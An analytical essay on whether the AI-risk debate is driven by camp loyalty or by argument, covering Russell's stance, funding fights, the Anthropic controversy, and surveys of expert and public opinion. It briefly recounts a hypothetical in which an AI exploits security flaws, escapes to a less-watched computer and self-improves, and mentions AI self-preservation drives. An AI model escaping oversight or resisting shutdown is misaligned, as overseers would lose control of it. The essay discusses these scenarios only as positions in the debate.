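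The Future of Life Institute lists Stuart Russell among the most prominent signers of the 2023 pause letter. Speaking to the World Economic Forum in *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, he denied that the letter called for a ban on AI research. He said developers should hold back more powerful models until regulation caught up, because governments move slowly and the technology was moving fast.

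In 2025 Russell signed the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which goes further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed. Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

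That description is generous, since the text uses the word "prohibition". He can defend it by comparing the prohibition to drug regulation. A company may not sell a drug until it has shown that the drug is safe, and nobody thinks the regulator is against drugs. The comparison holds as long as somebody could meet the conditions. If scientists never agree that superintelligence is controllable, the prohibition will be permanent, which some signers would welcome.

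None of this makes Russell anti-AI. The statement covers one kind of system, and he has spent years on designs meant to make that kind of system safe. His 2019 point that a person can describe a danger without wanting to outlaw its source also still holds. But he can no longer treat as silly the suspicion that a warning about AI will lead to a call for prohibition, because accelerationists can now point to a document with his name on it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went beyond open letters and introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress.

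His old practical objection to a ban, that nobody can outlaw work done on whiteboards, is also weaker now. The pause letter targeted the training of very large models, which requires big concentrations of computing power that its signers wanted governments to track. Governments can find data centers more easily than they can detect work on whiteboards, though this helps less if researchers learn to build dangerous systems with modest hardware.

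### People who belong to neither camp

The first work cited in the pause letter is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four are leading figures in AI ethics, the research community associated with present social harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labor. Within ten days of the letter's release, they published a statement against it. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

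They complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms that companies are causing now, flatters those companies by making their products sound almost godlike, and shifts blame from the people who deploy a system to the system itself. A chief executive who warns senators about a future superintelligence may also spend less of the hearing explaining how his company's current models were trained.

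The argument depends on whether concern about one danger reduces concern about the other. Sometimes it must, but in other cases the same law would serve both groups. The pause letter called for independent audits and for liability when AI causes harm. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter proposing three American policies against both current and future harms. The ethicists' suspicions about motives are harder to answer with shared policies, because a company can back a sensible law for a selfish reason.

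Doomers and accelerationists can look like one camp to critics on the AI ethics side. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group effective altruism with transhumanism and several other movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and argue that they share a history and a fascination with building godlike machines. Verdon and Yudkowsky agree that superintelligence is possible and would change everything, a premise Bender doubts.

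AFP's classification leaves all of this out and names nobody whose main concern is present harm. It counts Amodei as a doomer, although his company builds some of the most powerful models in the world, and Yann LeCun as an accelerationist, apparently because he thinks the warnings are overblown. Someone could think that and still want strict rules. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) is a better guide, although it is three years older. Its three factions are people worried about the far future, people worried about chatbots and deepfakes today, and people who care mainly about revenue or national security.

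Even that leaves out defenders of open models, which anyone can download and modify. When the French company Mistral came last in a safety ranking in July 2026, it told Axios that the ranking penalized openness (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It argued that letting a few companies decide in private what was safe for everyone else was also a risk. Mistral has a product to sell, but many ethicists and safety researchers share its worry about concentrated power.

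### Campaign money

Before the 2026 midterm elections, both camps raised campaign money, and much of the fight between doomers and accelerationists became a fight between AI investors. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor regulating AI. AFP reported that Andreessen and his allies were funding politicians in both parties, and that Anthropic was leading an effort to match them.

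The dispute became nastier after September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that Coxon's posts drew 173 million views. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts attacking people who warn about AI and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine increased sharply right after the resignation. Johnston traced much of the traffic to accounts linked to Andreessen's firm, Leading the Future, the White House and other political groups.

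Johnston runs the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, so he is not neutral. Because he searched for accounts that promoted the attacks, his sample cannot show how much of the wider backlash the industry was responsible for. Spontaneous annoyance at posts that everybody had just seen would likely also cause a sudden jump. He acknowledges that some of the busiest accounts had no known ties to the industry, and that the safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism too.

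Accelerationists, in turn, accuse safety advocates of being a well-financed cult, or a front for companies that want to crush their competitors. These accusers often invest in those competitors. Money flows to both sides, and disclosing it is useful, but disclosure can't show whether people on either side believe what they say, let alone whether they are right.

### Anthropic in autumn 2026

Anthropic builds frontier AI and says that frontier AI could be catastrophic, so it is a good test of whether camps punish their members for conceding a point to the other side.

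Accelerationists have treated Anthropic much as Russell would have predicted, as the industry's main source of doom-mongering. Johnston reports that the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", a slogan that names an enemy without making any claim about a model. Anthropic took the hostility seriously enough to tell investors about it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that the company's filing for its stock market listing mentioned possible "disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance.

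Then the safety side attacked Anthropic too. On November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, CAIS organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signers within a week.

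Its signatories do not fit into two camps. Verdon, who wants to speed up AI, signed, and so did the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt it, and Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's institute. Torres signed alongside allies of the effective altruists, despite having criticized those allies for years. Pinker also signed, days before his long reply to Alexander. Russell was not on the list that day, but the executive director of his Berkeley center was.

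They could all sign partly because CAIS drafted the statement to report what Anthropic warns of without asserting that the warning is true. Soares can read it as a charge of recklessness and Pinker as one of hypocrisy. The phrase "self-serving regulation" is equally open to different readings. Accelerationists have long complained that Anthropic wants too much regulation, whereas CAIS, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), accuses it of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

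Some of the charges are about conduct. Constantin reports the complaint that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and CAIS also objects that the company pitches self-improving AI to investors as an advantage. Anyone can check the first against the company's published policy and the second against its prospectus. The claim that Anthropic is trying to "amass power in the name of the greater good" is about motive, and outsiders have much less evidence for judging it. Loyalty may play some part in that claim, since Anthropic came out of the community that worries about AI risk and people are often angriest at a former ally.

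Commercial interests also matter here. Dan Hendrycks, who heads CAIS, has advised Elon Musk's company xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and one of xAI's founders signed. The Future of Life Institute's founder and its president also signed, although the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had given failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral but not to Anthropic. These positions can be consistent, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe. The organizers say they singled out Anthropic because it is the only company that sells itself as the safe one.

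Amodei's defense is an argument about consequences. In an essay quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic was seeking "a middle way". Coxon had described the same reasoning less kindly. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes him telling readers that the company's leaders "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

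Members of the safety side spoke openly about all this, although Russell's account of traitors, if it applied to them, would have had them keep quiet to protect the one large company that shares their fears. They had spoken up before, too. In 2025 *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the effective altruists' forum, aired accusations that Anthropic had hidden non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and that its oversight was weak. Coxon's fiercest critics, at least in Johnston's sample, came from the accelerationist side, even though he was attacking the company they liked least.

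## Are arguments about AI risk judged by camp or by merit?

The posts Johnston collected show people in the AI debate attacking one another for who they are, but they don't show how anyone weighs an argument. A person can call effective altruists a cult and still have sound reasons for rejecting their arguments.

Disagreement doesn't show that people judge arguments by camp, even when their beliefs come in clusters. Someone who expects future AI systems to have no goals of their own should also expect people to be able to switch them off, since the second belief more or less follows from the first. Because beliefs are connected in this way, careful people who had never heard of either camp would still end up in clusters.

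A better test is to keep the argument fixed and change the source. Suppose an experimenter shows accelerationists and doomers the same paragraph about AI risk, signed "Marc Andreessen" for half of each group and "Eliezer Yudkowsky" for the other half. If both groups rate it higher under the same name, they may just think that person knows more. If accelerationists rate it higher under Andreessen's name and doomers under Yudkowsky's, they are judging at least partly by camp.

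If Russell is right, camps should also punish members who concede points to the other side. A researcher could test this by comparing how a camp treats those members with how it treats members who make equally well-supported points that help the camp.

### When a source is fair evidence

Judging a claim by its source is sometimes reasonable. Most people can't check a claim about what happens inside an AI laboratory, so they have good reason to ask who is making it and what that person stands to lose.

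As an invented example, suppose an insider will warn about a system with probability 0.30 if the risk is high and 0.03 if it is low. A listener who hears a warning should multiply the odds of high risk by 0.30 / 0.03 = 10. Silence is weaker evidence and multiplies the odds by 0.70 / 0.97, or about 0.72. A listener who started at 20 percent should move to about 71 percent after a warning and to about 15 percent after silence.

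Now suppose that colleagues punish anyone who speaks up, and both probabilities fall to a fifth of their earlier values, 0.06 and 0.006. A warning still multiplies the odds by 10, but silence multiplies them by 0.94 / 0.994, or about 0.95, which barely lowers the listener's estimate, from 20 percent to 19. If ten insiders decide independently whether to speak up about a system that really is dangerous, the chance that at least one does falls from 97 percent to 46 percent. Listeners who don't know about the punishment will find the silence more reassuring than they should.

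The same arithmetic shows when to ignore a source. If a competitor is equally likely to call a company reckless whether or not it is, the accusation multiplies the odds that the company is reckless by 1, leaving them unchanged.

This reasoning applies much less to an argument that readers can check. Given Russell's assumptions, whether his coffee robot has a reason to press the button doesn't depend on who works it out, so readers have no good reason to accept the answer from one camp and reject it from the other. Most arguments about AI risk are harder to classify because they combine steps that anyone can check with judgments about how engineers or companies will behave, where the speaker's experience is relevant.

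### Nuclear power, climate and GM food

Research on Russell's historical parallels supports him on climate, partly on nuclear power, and hardly at all on GM food, at least for the American public.

In 2012, Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people perceive risk, and his colleagues published a survey of 1,540 American adults in *Nature Climate Change*. They found that people who scored well on science and numeracy disagreed with one another about climate change more than low scorers did, which is evidence against the common idea that people disagree about it because they know too little science. Among people with egalitarian and communal values, high scorers were slightly more worried about the climate than low scorers, while among people with hierarchical and individualist values, they were less worried. The gap between the two groups was also wider among high scorers on nuclear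 power.

Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose that person friends, so people use whatever reasoning skill they have to stay in line with their group. This is close to Russell's idea, and it would explain why clever people defend weak arguments. But a survey like this shows a pattern of opinion without showing how people formed those opinions.

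GM food doesn't divide Americans by party the way climate change does. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2016 whether genetically modified foods were worse for health than other foods, 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats said yes. In another Pew survey that year, 79 percent of liberal Democrats and 15 percent of conservative Republicans said that human activity was warming the planet. Russell could answer that he was writing about seed companies and campaigners, who can be tribal even if most voters pay no attention. That is probably true, but it means that a technology can have hostile camps for decades without the public joining them.

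Experiments can show the effect of a source more directly. Ma and Miles (2025), in *Uncertain Signals*, described a hypothetical American trade agreement to survey respondents and varied at random which parties supported it. Approval fell when respondents learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the rival party supported it. Respondents weren't necessarily reasoning badly, since a voter who can't read a trade agreement may reasonably rely on a party that usually shares her interests, just as a listener relies on an insider.

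In a classic 1951 study, the psychologist Stanley Schachter had student clubs discuss what to do with a juvenile delinquent, and planted paid confederates among them. One confederate disagreed with the group throughout, one disagreed at first and then came around, and one always agreed. When the members later ranked one another, they put the holdout at the bottom and wanted to give him the dull jobs. They liked the convert about as much as the one who had always agreed. The study suggests that groups can punish dissent even when little is at stake and the dissent doesn't help an opposing side, although Schachter's holdout was defending an unpopular opinion rather than conceding a fact.

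Dissent may also change how people feel about the groups involved. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans discussed political issues with partisan chatbots. Participants felt warmer toward the other party when its chatbot unexpectedly agreed with them, and colder toward their own party when its chatbot unexpectedly disagreed. Both effects reduced polarization, but participants' opinions on the issues didn't change. If human speakers have the same effect, a member who concedes a point improves his camp's standing with opponents but damages it with supporters, which would give the camp a motive to keep him quiet.

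### What the experts disagree about

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of people who work on AI, conducted partly because the online debate had "begun to turn tribal". ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people by the end of February 2025, most of them authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. Their answers to nine statements formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and believed they could always switch off a misbehaving system. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

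These beliefs belong together logically, so the clusters are not much evidence of tribalism, and some of the other answers are evidence against it. About 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Respondents in industry also agreed least that safety work slows progress and wastes time. They averaged 1.86 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant strong agreement, compared with 2.14 among safety researchers, although both groups were small.

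Field suggests that skeptics may simply not know the literature. Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was just −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term, 15 percent thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

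Survey respondents who knew more about AI safety also worried more about it, but the worry may just as easily have come first. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship program. They knew the vocabulary and feared the risk, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation. LeCun argued with Russell about instrumental convergence in a long thread and remained unconvinced. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the skepticism in the survey, but it doesn't explain the clusters in the responses.

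Field also gave each respondent one of four passages at random. Three discussed the dangers of technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed after any of them. Field thinks this may show that people are defensive, but only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the test could have detected only a large effect. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but because the author changed along with the text, the survey can't separate the effect of his name from the effect of his argument.

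Some people do change their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard raised the audience's median estimate of existential risk from 50 to 70 percent. The audience members had chosen to attend and were already very worried, so we can learn little from them about committed skeptics. Those who knew more about the subject beforehand changed their views less, perhaps because of entrenched loyalties or because they had already heard the arguments.

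### Taking the arguments apart

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (first version December 2025, revised September 2026) examined the arguments themselves. They used language models to extract guests' arguments about AI risk from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, and to divide each argument into premises about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one and looked for premises that could not both be true. They called a contradiction a "root" if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

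For Andreessen and Yudkowsky, the models found four contradictions and two root disagreements. Andreessen argues that warnings of extinction make no testable predictions, and that they contradict themselves because they assume a machine clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough to follow a rule blindly. Yudkowsky describes an AI that finds security flaws, escapes to a computer that people watch less closely, and improves itself there until it can kill everyone. The root disagreements are about whether such arguments have any testable content and whether the escape story is coherent.

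People can discuss both objections without mentioning a camp. Russell's King Midas problem answers the charge of self-contradiction, because a machine can be brilliant at pursuing a bad objective. Andreessen's complaint about testability is harder to dismiss. Nobody can safely test the last step of Yudkowsky's sequence, although someone could test whether an AI system deceives its operators.

Other pairs of speakers disagreed in similar ways. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and found that 82 percent reached conflicting conclusions. Causal claims made up 40 percent of the roots of these disagreements, forecasts 26 percent, current facts 19 percent and values only 11 percent. Causal claims and forecasts were well above their share of the premises, while current facts made up 39 percent of the premises, so the two sides mostly agree about the present.

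People in this debate don't dispute plain facts as they do over the climate. That is mildly reassuring, because one might expect such disputes if loyalty governed the whole debate. But Koçak and colleagues explicitly make no claims about why people argue as they do, and a partisan can produce a good argument. Loyalty also has the most room to influence forecasts, because nobody can check them yet.

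Their method may also make the speakers' reasoning look better than it was. The models filled in unstated premises by assuming that each speaker was coherent, and 76 percent of the conclusions depended on at least one such premise. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which suggests that the models interpreted the material accurately. Their review can't show whether the speakers would have given the same reasons for a claim made by the other side.

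### An attempt to settle it

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, had already run an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the 2024 report by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and their colleagues, describes how 22 participants took part in two groups. The concerned group were experts in the field, and most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent.

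Neither group moved much toward the other. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

The skeptics may have been stubborn, but they were mostly professional forecasters with no AI industry to defend. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were also much closer than their shorter-term ones. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. People defending a camp would have little reason to concede so much about the distant future. The two groups seem to have disagreed mainly about how quickly AI could become dangerous and how well people would respond.

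The team published a journal version in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Koçak and colleagues cite it as independent support for their finding that the dispute is more about causes and forecasts than morals.

### Researchers who don't work together

AI safety and AI ethics look more like separate groups. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and a language model to identify work on either subject. It reports that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. It also found that 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected through five or fewer coauthor links, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled at random.

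The division is real but less dramatic than the paper suggests. It emphasizes that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the communities, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when the labels were shuffled, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network. Under the paper's own classification, 51 percent of authors with two or more papers are also mixed.

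People write papers with colleagues who share their subject and methods, so a chemist who never publishes with a botanist isn't being tribal. Separation could let distrust grow, because people who never work together have fewer chances to correct their impressions of one another, but a count of coauthors can't measure distrust.

### The public

Republicans and Democrats don't correspond to accelerationists and doomers, but politicians could teach voters which side to take. So far they seem to have had little success in doing so on the risks themselves. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll reported in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said AI would threaten the future of humanity. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes an Annenberg Public Policy Center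 survey of 1,330 adults in which two-thirds thought the government had done too little about AI. The parties hardly differed on this, although they were 65 to 76 points apart on almost every other issue.

Republicans and Democrats differ more over whom to trust. Tech Brew (2025) reported a Pew survey in which 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats were again the more doubtful party in February 2026, whereas Republicans had been more doubtful before the shift. People may just trust a government more when their own party runs it. In May, Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a 1-point gap in 2024.

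*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against limits on state AI laws. It randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI. Trump voters favored Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harms to children, and Harris voters favored Democrats who would do the same. Voters in both parties could evidently support stricter rules without feeling they had joined the other side.

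Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attributes the same argument about AI risk to different sources, but some studies come close. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) attributed messages about AI's effect on the environment to a scientist or a journalist and found that the messenger made very little difference to 2,142 Americans, though scientists and journalists aren't rival camps.

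The strongest hint that camp might matter comes from *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. The chatbot persuaded people less when the experimenters had described it as biased against their party. Russell feared this kind of effect, but the study concerned economics rather than AI risk, and it can be reasonable to be wary of a biased source that may be choosing its facts.

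Toscano and Stone came closest to testing the AI debate itself. They showed people statements by Andreessen, Altman, Senator Josh Hawley, Pope Leo XIV and the Trump administration's AI adviser, David Sacks, with the names removed. Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation got the least support, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing. The Pope's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment" got the most, with 60 percent agreeing. The study did not include a second group that read the same statements with the names attached, which would have made it a source-swap experiment.
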